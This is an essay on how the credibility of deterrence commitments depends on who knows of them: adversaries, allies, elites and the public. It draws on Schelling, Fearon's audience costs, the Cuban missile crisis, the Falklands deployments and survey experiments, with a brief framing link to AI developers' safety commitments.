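# Public awareness and the credibility of deterrence commitments in defence and AI safety

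## Deterrence, credibility and the question of who must know

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect that acting would leave them worse off. Governments use it to prevent invasions and nuclear attacks, usually by making a commitment, which is a declared or built-in undertaking to act in a stated way if a stated event occurs, such as defending an ally if a neighbour invades it. A commitment deters only so far as it has credibility, which is the degree to which the intended audience expects its maker to carry it out. Strategists have argued since the start of the nuclear age about where credibility comes from, including whether the adversary, the allies being protected or the citizens of the country making the commitment must know of it before it can work. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), because companies that develop it publish commitments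 to restrict or halt work on models that prove too dangerous.

Canada's force in Latvia shows why it is hard to say who must know about a commitment for it to deter. Canada took the lead of the NATO battlegroup there in 2017 to help deter a Russian invasion. Carleton University's *Willing to do Nothing* describes the wider mission, of which the battlegroup is part, as the Canadian Armed Forces' largest overseas. Suppose a poll found that most Canadians did not know the battlegroup existed. Would that result weaken the deterrent? A Russian planner might ignore it, since he can count the vehicles in Latvia whether or not Canadians know about them. Or he might reason that a prime minister could easily abandon a promise voters never knew about, and conclude that Canada is less committed than the vehicles suggest.

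### Deterrence, extended deterrence and commitment

A defender can deter by denial or by punishment. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 study for the US Army by Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, describes denial as building up enough military strength that the aggressor expects its attack to fail. Punishment means threatening retaliation that would make the aggressor regret the attack even if it succeeded. Most strategies mix the two, and a deployment abroad can serve either. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* treats the ability to reinforce an ally quickly as a signal of denial, and the positioning of extra strike weapons as a threat of punishment.

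Deterrence by punishment depends more on credibility than deterrence by denial does. An aggressor can see defensive forces on the ground, and their presence is some evidence that the defender is willing to fight. But the aggressor has to guess whether the defender would retaliate at the risk of a wider war. Some of the classic theorists whom Mazarr and colleagues review thought denial more persuasive for this reason.

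Credibility is hardest to establish in extended deterrence, which means deterring an attack on an ally rather than on oneself. Thomas Schelling, an economist and a founder of the field, suggested very tentatively in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to fight for the homeland is credible even if unspoken, whereas a government has to work to make its threats about anything abroad believable. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* reprints the passage. In a 1959 lecture, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the economist Daniel Ellsberg had explained the underlying difficulty. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so every threat is somewhat implausible at first. If an ally is invaded, deterrence has already failed, and the defender must either go to war or break its promise. One remedy Ellsberg listed was to put up a forfeit, something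 the threatener will lose by not acting. A leader's standing with voters could serve as one.

Governments make commitments through both words and actions. HCSS's *Deterrence Warning Messages* (2025), a guide for NATO, covers spoken and written warnings from senior officials, governments and international organisations. Governments can also commit through action by stationing troops on an ally's soil. Mazarr and colleagues observe that this is not strictly a threat, but that it strengthens the promise to defend the ally and carries an implicit threat of escalation. Even a force too small to stop an attack, known as a tripwire force, may have this effect if its loss would draw its country into the war.

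The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that a threat harms its maker when it fails to influence the opponent. While a deterrent threat works, the public pays for the garrison and sees nothing happen, which may be one reason citizens can live for decades under a commitment without noticing it.

### Known, understood and believed

A commitment is known if its audience is aware that it exists, understood if they have a roughly correct idea of what would trigger it and what its maker would then do, and believed if they expect the maker to follow through. These are separate conditions, though people often confuse them.

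People can know of a commitment and misunderstand it. A Canadian could know that her country has soldiers in Latvia but think they are instructors who would leave if fighting started. She could know of the North Atlantic Treaty but not realise that it lets each member decide what help to give. People can also understand a commitment almost perfectly and still doubt that it will be kept. Every European government knows Article 5, the clause of the treaty that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. At a press conference in February 2025, President Trump said that he supported it, but added that he did not think there would be any reason for it. Freedman wrote in the journal *Survival* that European governments could take no real comfort from such statements, since they gave little indication of what Trump would do in an emergency. People can also believe in a commitment that was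 never announced. In Schelling's example of the homeland, others expect a government to resist an invasion of its own capital even if it has never publicly promised to.

The invented poll measures only whether Canadians know of the battlegroup. Whether the commitment is credible enough to prevent an invasion depends on what Moscow believes. Mazarr and colleagues argue that a deterrent measure matters only through its effect on the perceptions of the state considering aggression. DGAP's *Deterring Russia from Military Aggression Against Europe's NATO Allies* (2025), a German policy brief, likewise bases effective deterrence on how the aggressor perceives Europe's military resources and political will. The poll therefore matters to deterrence only if Canadians' ignorance of the battlegroup can lead Moscow to doubt the commitment.

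### The adversary's decision rule

A simple model shows where such a path would have to run. Suppose that the adversary gains G if it attacks and the defender stays out, and loses L if it attacks and the defender fights. Let p be the adversary's own estimate of the probability that the defender will fight, and set the value of not attacking at zero. The expected value of an attack is then

(1 − p)G − pL.

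The adversary holds back when this is less than zero, which happens when

p > G/(G + L).

If G = 20 and L = 80, the threshold is 20/100, so p must exceed 0.2 to deter an attack. If the adversary puts the chance of a fight at 0.3, an attack is worth 14 − 24 = −10, and it does not attack. If it puts the chance at 0.1, an attack is worth 18 − 8 = 10, and it attacks. These numbers are illustrative, but an adversary can be deterred even when it thinks a fight is unlikely. In this example, an adversary that thinks the defender's promise is probably a bluff, and puts the chance of a fight at only 0.25, still expects to lose by attacking.

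Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, worked through the same logic with a decision tree. An aggressor who stands to gain 10 or lose 10 is deterred only if it puts the chance of retaliation at one half or more. If it puts that chance at only 0.1 and values the prize at 20, the loss has to reach 180 to deter it. In this model, a larger punishment can make up for a weaker commitment, and the unlimited loss threatened by nuclear weapons would lower the required probability to almost nothing. Vick argued that credibility still matters, citing evidence from experimental psychology that most people treat a very small probability of a terrible event as if it were zero, as they do when they board an aeroplane. The adversary's estimate of the chance of retaliation therefore has to be clearly above zero, however large the loss.

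The value of not attacking is not always zero, either. Governments compare an attack with their other options, and Mazarr and colleagues argue that aggression comes from desperation more often than from opportunism. They give the example of the Soviet leaders in 1979, who feared losing a client state so much that they played down the risks of invading Afghanistan. If the adversary in the numerical example values not attacking at −20, the threshold doubles to 0.4, and a commitment that was credible enough before may no longer be so, even though neither the defender nor its public has changed.

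In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) used a similar threshold, which he called the "critical risk", for a different problem. He asked how likely the Soviet Union would have to think an American nuclear strike was before it preferred to strike first. In that setting, a higher Soviet estimate makes war more likely, so a defender cannot assume that looking readier to fight is always safer.

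Vick acknowledged that leaders do not make such calculations, that the values a theorist puts in are arbitrary, and that their precision is false. The rule is still useful for sorting the ways in which deterrence can change. Forces already in place that could slow an invasion reduce what the aggressor gains even if no further help arrives; if they cut G from 20 to 10, the threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. They have this effect whether or not anyone in the defender's country has heard of them. Public opinion in that country enters mainly through p, because the adversary may consider it when judging whether the defender would fight.

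### Four audiences

The rule uses the estimate made by the adversary's leaders. They have intelligence services and military staffs, and they can read a treaty or a deployment order that few Canadians will ever see.

The same commitment must also reassure allies, giving them confidence that their protector will defend them. Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, is supposed to have said that deterring the Soviet Union took only 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation, while reassuring the allies took 95 per cent. In terms of the rule, a threshold of 5 per cent means that the aggressor stands to lose nineteen times what it could win. An ally wants to know whether help will come, and a one in twenty chance would not reassure a country that would be overrun without it. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) disputes the maxim as a guide to the present,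 but a measure can still succeed with one audience and do little for another. RAND's work on Russia and Iran found security cooperation important for reassurance but its deterrent effect unclear. In Lithuania, where Germany is stationing a brigade, the Ministry of National Defence reported in *Opinion poll finds NATO allies in Lithuania deter aggression* that 84 per cent of respondents agreed that the deployed NATO forces deter aggression and 91 per cent supported the allied presence. These figures are good evidence of reassurance but no evidence of what Russian leaders think.

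Elites at home are the legislators, officials, party colleagues and journalists who follow foreign policy for a living. They are likely to know of a deployment that most voters have missed, and they can punish a leader without an election. Their reactions can also differ from the public's. In *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?*, Ward and Musgrave consider separately how American deaths might affect public support for a war and how they might affect authorisation by Congress.

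The wider public at home is everyone outside the elites, and it is the group that ordinary opinion polls sample. The public and the elites together make up the domestic audience, the people who can reward or punish a leader for keeping or breaking a commitment.

### The awareness argument

The worry about the Canadian poll can now take the form of an argument:

1. A threat deters only if the adversary knows of it and expects the defender to carry it out.
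2. The adversary expects this because the defender's leader would pay a price at home for failing to do so.
3. Most of the public does not know of the commitment.
4. A public that does not know of a commitment cannot punish its breach.

Therefore the commitment deters little.

The argument has some merit. The decision rule supports the first premise, at least where deterrence rests on the threat of a fight. The political penalty in the second premise is what political scientists call an audience cost. According to *The tripwire effect* (2023), claims for the deterrent value of forward deployments often rest on a similar assumption, that an attack on the troops would bring strong domestic pressure to intervene and that the prospect of this pressure constrains leaders in advance. The third premise is factual, and surveys can settle it for each commitment. The fourth seems plausible, but it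 leaves open whether the public must already know when the poll is taken or only when the leader breaks the promise.

The second and third premises concern different groups. Political consequences "at home" could come from the whole domestic audience, including elites, while the poll covers only the wider public. If a parliament and a governing party would turn on a prime minister who abandoned Latvia, the adversary has reason to expect such consequences however little the average voter knows.

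The larger gap is between the premises and the conclusion. Premises 3 and 4 remove one reason for the adversary to expect a fight: the political penalty the defender's leaders would face at home for breaking the commitment. The conclusion that the commitment deters little follows only if that penalty is the main source of credibility. Credibility also comes from the defender's interest in the ally's survival, its ability to fight without unbearable losses, and its reputation with other allies and adversaries, who would draw their own conclusions from a broken promise.

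How much this matters depends on how close the adversary's estimate of the chance of a fight is to the threshold, which is still 0.2 here. If interests, capability and reputation alone put the estimate at 0.15, and the expected political penalty at home adds 0.10, the total is 0.25 and deterrence holds. Without that penalty, the estimate falls to 0.15 and the adversary attacks. In that case the awareness argument is right, and public ignorance could lead to war. But if the other sources alone give 0.50, losing the same 0.10 lowers the estimate from 0.60 to 0.50, and the adversary is still deterred. A poll of Canadians could help to show how much of the 0.10 is in doubt, but not whether the rest of Moscow's estimate is closer to 0.15 or 0.50.

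## Whether the adversary must know of the commitment

The first premise of the awareness argument is that a threat deters only if the adversary knows of it and believes it. The need for knowledge is nearly true by definition, since a threat cannot deter someone who has never heard of it. It is less clear how much the adversary must know or how it must find out. Several governments seem to have deterred attacks with weapons they would not admit to owning, or with promises they refused to spell out.

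Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of why an adversary must know of a threat in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*. He distinguished brute force, which overcomes an opponent's strength, from the threat of pain, which gives the opponent a reason to behave differently. An army can take a hill by force even if the defenders never learn why it came. A threat of pain influences an adversary only while the side making it can still withhold the violence, and only if the adversary understands which of his own actions would bring it on. War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a US Army War College discussion of Schelling, says that creating this understanding takes work, and contrasts it with holding a big club and trusting the enemy to work out what it means.

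In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes pedestrians who walk out against the lights and make trucks stop for them. He uses the example to show that a threat can succeed even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than anyone. The example also depends on the driver seeing the pedestrian in time. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van is just as committed to crossing, but can't deter a driver who doesn't see them until it is too late to stop.

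People can therefore sometimes escape a threat by being impossible to reach. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) treats this tactic as part of bargaining. A kidnapper cannot extort a family that never receives the ransom note, so the threatener has to get the message to the decision-maker in terms that person understands and early enough to affect the decision.

### The secret doomsday machine

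Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) gives an extreme example of the problem. A rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has built a machine that will wipe out life on Earth if the Soviet Union is attacked, and that nobody can switch it off. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, objects that the machine is pointless if it is a secret, and the ambassador replies that the premier was going to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday.

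The machine is about as strong as a commitment can be, because no one in Moscow can back down. But the Americans have never heard of it, so it doesn't raise their estimate of the chance of retaliation. It can only make the outcome worse once deterrence has failed. Announcing it might not have stopped the general, who is insane, but it would have given the president a very good reason to make sure that no general could launch bombers on his own authority.

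At least one Soviet official recognised that the adversary should know of a commitment to retaliate. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) describes an internal Central Committee document from 1985 by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's Military Industry Department. Belyakov complained that planners had neglected a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory strike, which the top leadership would activate in a crisis. He added in parentheses that the adversary should be notified.

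According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the Soviet Union never built that system. It did build Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which people often confuse with it. Perimeter uses rockets to transmit launch orders to missile silos if an attack has destroyed the ordinary lines of communication, and on this account it has no automatic response. Nicholas Thompson's report in *Wired* was more alarming, presenting Perimeter as a doomsday system that was still running. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) introduced American readers to that report.

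Moscow did not publicise Perimeter. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, wrote about it in the *New York Times* in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet rocket forces, also helped make such systems public, and Hoffman (2012) found his candour remarkable for a man with his background.

Yarynich told Thompson that one reason to build such a system and keep quiet about it was to calm the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who is confident that his forces could retaliate after his death is under less pressure to launch on a doubtful radar warning. If that was the purpose, Perimeter may have made nuclear war less likely without deterring the United States at all. American planners already assumed that a good part of the Soviet arsenal would survive to hit back, and that assumption deterred them whether or not they knew how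 the order to retaliate would be sent.

### Cuba in 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union left the United States unaware of nuclear weapons that were already in Cuba. During the summer and autumn of 1962, it shipped medium-range nuclear missiles to the island, along with nearly a hundred smaller nuclear warheads for short-range rockets, coastal cruise missiles and light bombers. Soviet troops could have used the smaller warheads against an American landing.

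American aircraft photographed the medium-range missiles in mid-October. They later photographed a launcher for the Luna, a short-range rocket that could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The US government did not know that the nuclear warheads had arrived, so President Kennedy's advisers debated an invasion without knowing whether the first troops ashore would face them. Robert McNamara, who had helped to plan for the landing as Kennedy's defence secretary, learned of the warheads thirty years later, at a conference in Havana in 1992.

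If Kennedy had invaded, the tactical weapons might have destroyed the beachhead and begun a nuclear war, but they could not help to prevent an invasion because he did not know about them. He had other reasons for caution, including the missiles he knew about and the fear that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would respond by moving against West Berlin.

Fidel Castro had wanted the deployment made public. *Cuba on the Brink* (1993), the record of the Havana conference by James Blight, Bruce Allyn and David Welch, includes his reasons. Castro argued that Cuba and the Soviet Union had every right to make a defence agreement, just as the United States had placed missiles in Italy and Turkey, and that secrecy made a lawful act look illicit. He also argued that if the Soviet Union wanted the United States to understand that an attack on Cuba would mean war with the Soviet Union, it could say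 so in a public pact. In late August 1962 he sent Che Guevara and Emilio Aragonés to Moscow to ask Khrushchev to publish the agreement. Khrushchev refused because he planned to reveal the missiles in November, after the American congressional elections.

Castro was defending his own record, and he cared about legitimacy at least as much as deterrence. Khrushchev's caution also made some sense, because if he had announced the missiles in July, the United States might have blockaded or attacked Cuba before they were ready to fire. News of any commitment that takes time to build can provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent. That risk does not explain the silence about the tactical warheads, which had reached Cuba by early October. Once an invasion looked likely, telling Kennedy about them privately might have deterred him, though it might also have led him to bomb their storage sites first.

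### The Falklands in 1977 and 1982

Britain deployed a deterrent force in 1977 and told almost nobody. Argentina claims the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. In late 1976 Britain discovered an Argentine post on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island far to the south-east of the Falklands. In the autumn of 1977 the Argentine navy arrested nine Soviet and Bulgarian fishing vessels in Falklands waters and fired on one of them. Margaret Thatcher later recalled in Parliament that Argentina had warned Britain it would treat ships of any other flag the same way (Hansard, 1983). British intelligence thought an invasion unlikely but did not rule it out, and saw a high risk of forceful action if the talks due that December broke down.

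In 1977, James Callaghan's Labour government sent a nuclear-powered submarine to the Falklands and stationed two frigates about a thousand miles away. Ministers wanted to be able to convince Argentina, if necessary, that an attack would meet resistance, but they also agreed to keep the force covert. The talks went reasonably well and the ships went home. MercoPress' *Secret Task Force sent to defend Falklands in 1977* (2005) reports that the flotilla was credited with deterring a full-scale invasion. David Owen, foreign secretary at the time, later claimed that equally robust action would have prevented the invasion of 1982.

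The force can only have deterred Argentina if Argentina knew about it. On 30 March 1982, three days before the invasion, Callaghan told the Commons that a diplomatic solution had followed in 1977 once the ships' presence "became known, without fuss and publicity". After the war, a committee under Lord Franks reviewed the government's conduct with full access to Cabinet and intelligence papers and found no evidence that the Argentine government had ever learned of the force. Thatcher challenged Callaghan to say what he had meant.

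He answered the next day but did not settle the matter. According to Hansard, he stood by his original statement, accepted that the committee's finding was accurate, and revealed that he had chosen not to give the committee evidence on the point. When a Conservative member asked him whether the Argentine authorities had known, he declined to go further. He did say that he had told the Cabinet to describe the ships, if anyone asked, as being on a normal exercise, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to deliver a threat.

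In a passage of his memoirs quoted in the Dictionary of Falklands Biography's *Callaghan, (Leonard) James*, Callaghan writes that Britain made no formal communication to Argentina, but that he informed the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, before the ships sailed. He hoped that some information would reach the Argentine forces, and thought it possible that it did. Wicks, in Thatcher's office, complained in *Memoirs/Falklands*, a minute to the prime minister, that Callaghan was construing history to give the impression of a tip-off. *Earlier Falklands War averted?*, a press account of the government papers, goes further than Callaghan and asserts that Argentina received a private warning about the submarine.

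If the hint reached Argentina, Britain made a private threat and Argentina may have heeded it. If it did not, the ships deterred nobody and Argentina held back for other reasons, of which at least two are plausible. The talks still gave it some hope of gaining sovereignty, and Thatcher pointed out that it had shelved an earlier invasion plan, before the ships sailed, because it could not count on support from the Third World or the Communist bloc. The Franks committee's finding makes the second explanation more likely, but the committee worked from British evidence, which is a limited guide to what a few admirals in Buenos Aires had heard.

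When Lord Carrington, Thatcher's foreign secretary, heard about the 1977 deployment in March 1982, he asked whether the Argentines had known of it. When told they had not, he thought it less relevant to his own situation. Richard Luce, his junior minister, later said in the Commons that Argentina could always have waited for such ships to leave, provided it knew they were there.

By 1982 Britain's commitment to the islands was public. General Galtieri, the head of the Argentine junta, knew of it but did not believe it, so it failed to deter him. Luce told the Commons on 23 March that any British government had a duty to defend the islanders to the best of its ability. Denis Healey, by then in opposition, said afterwards that this was hardly a formidable warning, because Britain had no such ability and Argentina knew it. The government had also decided to withdraw HMS *Endurance*, the patrol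 ship that symbolised its interest in the area, which would have cost £3 million to keep. Healey quoted an interview in which Galtieri said that he had judged a British response "scarcely possible and totally improbable".

The last warning reached Galtieri only when the Argentine fleet was already approaching the islands. Thatcher had asked President Reagan to pass it on, but Galtieri at first refused to take Reagan's call. Healey thought Galtieri would very probably have turned his ships back if Thatcher had told him directly that a British task force was on its way. That is speculation, and the Franks committee declined to say whether any different British action would have prevented the invasion.

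Ministers also had a reason to fear publicity. Francis Pym, Carrington's successor, argued that if Britain had sent a submarine in early March and the news had leaked, Argentina might have attacked while Britain was still unable to resist. A submarine did leave on 29 March, the press soon reported it, and Argentina invaded on 2 April. The reports did not necessarily cause the invasion. Pym's worry was the same as Khrushchev's, and it suggests that a defender may want the adversary to learn of a force only after it has arrived.

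### Undeclared weapons, vague promises and private threats

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and its leaders say only that it will not be the first country to introduce them into the Middle East. The historian Avner Cohen calls this policy "opacity" in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998). The deterrent is not secret, because foreign governments have assumed for decades that the weapons exist. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear plant, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs of the plant. Iranian generals have enough information to take the weapons into account without an official Israeli statement.

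An adversary cannot know when Israel would use its nuclear weapons. The weapons did not deter Egypt and Syria from going to war in 1973, when they attacked Israeli forces in territory that Israel had occupied six years earlier. Some scholars think that fear of nuclear retaliation kept their aims limited, while others think that their armies could not have done much more.

Deterrence can work even with weapons that do not exist. Saddam Hussein told his FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had resisted weapons inspections partly because he did not want Iran to see how weak Iraq had become. Iraq by then had no significant usable chemical or biological arsenal, so if Iran was deterred, it was by a mistaken belief. Saddam had not intended to frighten the United States, but the same belief helped the American government justify invading Iraq.

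American policy on Taiwan is vague in a different way. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States regards any attempt to settle the island's future by force as a matter of grave concern and commits to keeping the capacity to resist one. The act does not oblige it to fight. American governments have usually left open whether they would fight, partly so that Taiwan will not feel safe enough to declare independence. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, and each time officials insisted that the policy had not changed.

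China knows which action the United States opposes, and it can see the American bases in Japan and Guam and the arms that Washington sells to Taiwan. It is uncertain how the United States would respond. What China knows is enough to deter an invasion as long as Beijing thinks the chance of a fight is above the threshold in the adversary's decision rule. A clearer promise might raise Beijing's estimate of that chance, which is the main argument for dropping the ambiguity, but China would be learning about American resolve rather than discovering a commitment it had missed.

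Secret alliances are harder to explain away, because the partners conceal the promise itself. In 1879 Germany and Austria-Hungary agreed to help each other if Russia attacked either of them, and they kept the text secret. The agreement was still useful because each government knew what to expect from the other. But when war with Russia seemed possible in early 1888, they published it as a warning. Other secret agreements have nothing to do with deterrence. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland between them in a secret protocol, and publishing it would have undermined their plan by warning the Poles.

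A private threat reaches only the adversary. In *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), the political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki used a formal model to show why that can be an advantage. A leader who gives in to a public ultimatum looks weak at home, so he may prefer to fight. If the threat is private, he can give in without his own public finding out. A private threat may be less convincing, because the leader making it has not staked his reputation with voters. Kurizaki found that it can still succeed, because backing down does less political damage to the leader who receives it.

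Robert Kennedy used secrecy in a similar way when he met the Soviet ambassador on 27 October 1962. He warned that the missiles in Cuba had to go, and privately promised that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months. The warning was meant to reverse a deployment rather than deter one, and in this case secrecy protected the side making the threat from criticism for its own concession. But Khrushchev learned everything he needed to decide without either country's public hearing of the bargain, and he announced the withdrawal the next day.

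### Capabilities that lose their value once revealed

Some capabilities become much less useful once the adversary knows about them. Suppose a government has found a flaw that lets it shut down an enemy's air defences. To use the flaw as a deterrent, it must convince the enemy that the attack would work, but the most convincing evidence would also show the enemy what to repair. If the government keeps the flaw secret, it can still exploit it in a war, but the enemy won't be deterred by it. A government that wanted to deter a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage would face the same choice.

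In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that the decision to reveal a capability depends on how well the adversary could counter it once aware of it, and on whether the state has other means of achieving the same effect. A state with several ways into the adversary's air-defence network can reveal one and still use the others. If it has only one, and the adversary could close it within a week, revealing it would add very little deterrence and lose the state its only way in.

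A state can usually reveal a capability while withholding some details. Britain says publicly that it always has a submarine armed with nuclear missiles at sea, but keeps the submarine's position secret. A potential attacker therefore knows that it could not escape retaliation, but not where to find the submarine. Armies can similarly announce a deployment but withhold details that would expose the troops to attack. Hiding these details does not weaken deterrence much if the adversary can already see that the force is large enough to matter. Partial disclosure does not work for the flaw in the air defences, because the secret detail is itself the capability.

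A hidden capability can help to win a war without deterring it. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, it badly underestimated the Red Army. General Heinz Guderian wrote in his memoir *Panzer Leader* that Hitler told him that August that he would probably never have started the war if he had known that Guderian's pre-war figures for Soviet tanks were correct. A defeated general's account may be unreliable, and Guderian had published the figures, so Hitler had evidently disbelieved them. But the effect was much the same as if they had been secret. Soviet strength reduced what Germany could gain by invading but not what Hitler expected to gain, so it helped to stop his armies outside Moscow but did not deter the invasion.

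### How much the adversary must know

The adversary must know of the commitment, but only in outline. It has to know roughly which action would trigger a response, what kind of response is likely, and that the defender is capable of it. It also needs some assurance that it will be left alone if it holds back, because a threat gives it no reason for restraint if it expects an attack whatever it does. As Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence*, a gunman who threatens to shoot if you take another step must also imply that he will not shoot if you stop.

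The adversary does not have to know the size of every unit, the plan for using them, or whether the defender is certain to fight. The defender does not have to announce the commitment publicly either, because the adversary can learn of it from spies, satellites, newspapers or private messages. But a public statement is one of the more reliable ways to inform it. Staying silent is riskier because the adversary may never find out. Callaghan seems to have relied on a leak from his own intelligence service, and nobody has shown that the leak reached Buenos Aires.

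Moscow already knows this much about Canada's battlegroup in Latvia, which leaves the other half of the premise, whether it expects Canada to fight.

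## How a domestic audience can make a threat credible

The second premise of the awareness argument is that Moscow would expect Canada to fight because a prime minister who abandoned Latvia would lose support at home. Schelling hinted at the idea in a 1956 article on bargaining. The political scientist James Fearon later developed it into a formal theory of audience costs, and most research since has tested or attacked his version.

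### Fearon's model of a public crisis

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) treats a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which staying in does a side more harm the longer it lasts and the first side to quit loses. Two governments want the same thing, such as a piece of territory. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, for example by moving troops towards the border. If either attacks, war follows. Each leader knows better than his opponent how bad a war would be for his own side.

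In Fearon's model, a leader who backs down loses the territory and also incurs an audience cost, the extra penalty for retreating after a show of force or a public demand. The loss of territory is the same whenever the leader concedes. The audience cost starts at zero and grows as the confrontation goes on, because Fearon assumed that voters are harder on a leader who concedes after deploying troops than on one who concedes at once.

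The rising domestic penalty for backing down can eventually make the leader prefer to fight. Suppose, for illustration, that fighting would bring him a net loss of 20. On the first day he can concede without any penalty at home, so he prefers to concede. If each week of public confrontation adds 5 to the penalty, he would still concede after three weeks, when it stands at 15. After four weeks he is indifferent. After five weeks the penalty is 25, so he prefers to fight, even though war is no more attractive to him than it was at the start. In general, if the net loss from fighting is W and the domestic penalty for backing down is A, he fights only when A > W.

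The adversary can work this out too. Suppose it faces one of three equally likely kinds of leader, who would suffer a net loss of 5, 20 or 60 from fighting. If backing down carried no penalty at home, all three would concede, and the chance of a fight would be zero. Now suppose the leader makes a public threat and would lose 25 at home by abandoning it. The first two kinds would fight if challenged, so even if all three kinds would make the threat, the adversary should put the chance of a fight at two-thirds, well above the threshold of 0.2 in the earlier example.

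The adversary can also learn from a leader's decision to make the threat. The third kind of leader would lose 25 if the adversary called his bluff, so he has a reason to keep quiet unless he thinks the adversary will probably give way. If he keeps quiet, only leaders who would fight make the threat, so the adversary should be certain that a leader who makes it would fight.

In the full model, both governments do this at the same time. The leaders who least want a war tend to drop out early, so the longer a crisis lasts, the more reason each side has to believe the other will fight. But both leaders may come to prefer war to retreat before either has learned enough about the other. They then go to war over something neither would have fought for at the start.

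Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and he expected democracies to have the advantage over dictatorships. He also found that publicly known military power and interests have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both leaders took them into account when they decided to enter it. This second result limits how far the model applies to Latvia, because Canada's battlegroup is there to prevent a crisis from starting, and at that stage power and interests still have their full effect.

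### Tying hands and sinking costs

A leader can also show resolve by spending money in advance, for example by mobilising troops. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) calls this a sunk-cost signal and calls a public threat hand-tying. A public threat hurts the leader only if he fails to follow through, whereas the money spent on mobilisation is gone whatever happens next. Spending it doesn't make him more willing to fight later, but it can persuade the adversary because a government that cared little about the issue would not have spent it.

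Suppose each signal puts 25 at stake. If the adversary gives way, the leader who tied his hands loses nothing, while the one who mobilised has already lost 25. If the adversary goes ahead, the leader who mobilised can concede without losing any more, but the one who tied his hands must fight or lose 25 at home. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

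In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, but real leaders sometimes do. Fearon acknowledged that leaders often make vaguely threatening statements and later retreat, and he treated this as a puzzle for the theory. If adversaries know that some threats are bluffs, they learn less from a public threat than they would in the model.

A garrison abroad fits neither category exactly. Canada spends money on its battlegroup every year, and the troops may also make a war easier to win, which would lower the 20 in the example rather than raise the penalty for retreat. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's two: instalment costs, which are paid over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were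 low. A long deployment resembles an instalment cost, so Quek's evidence suggests that an expensive deployment would convince an adversary more than a cheap one.

### What survey experiments show about punishment

Fearon assumed that voters punish leaders who make empty threats. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters say they would do so. In its main experiment, about 1,100 American adults read about a country that sends its army to take over a neighbour. One group read that the president promised to stay out and did so. Another read that he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invader succeeded in both versions. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the empty threat.

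The penalty was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, such as by moving troops or briefly using force. It appeared throughout the population and was larger among politically active people, whom a leader has most reason to fear. When Tomz asked respondents why they disapproved, they tended to mention inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence, as the theory predicts.

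However, the two groups' stories differed in more than the broken promise, because the second president had also threatened a war, which some people dislike whether or not he means it. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the reaction to the threat from the reaction to backing down by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent approve of the president who stays out, 52 per cent of the one who threatens and fights, and 44 per cent of the one who threatens and backs down. The total penalty for the empty threat is then 16 points, of which 8 are for belligerence and 8 for inconsistency.

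Only the second 8 points can make the threat credible, because the president loses the first 8 as soon as he threatens and cannot win them back by fighting. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the relative size of the two penalties depends on whose support the leader needs. A leader with dovish supporters may lose more by threatening than by backing down afterwards.

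In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager points out that Tomz also left out the political damage of going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down still has no electoral reason to fight if the war would lose him 20. Trager's two survey experiments, on large representative samples, therefore measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Both a leader deciding what to do and an adversary trying to predict that decision need to compare approval across these outcomes.

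Leaders can also make excuses. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) tested how people respond to a president who says that new information made it wiser to back down, and found that this explanation reduced the penalty for doing so. According to an earlier draft, which Snyder and Borghard summarise in their historical critique of the theory, audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis. A prime minister who declined to fight for Latvia would try to do this, perhaps by announcing that the first reports of an attack were wrong or that the allies had found a better response.

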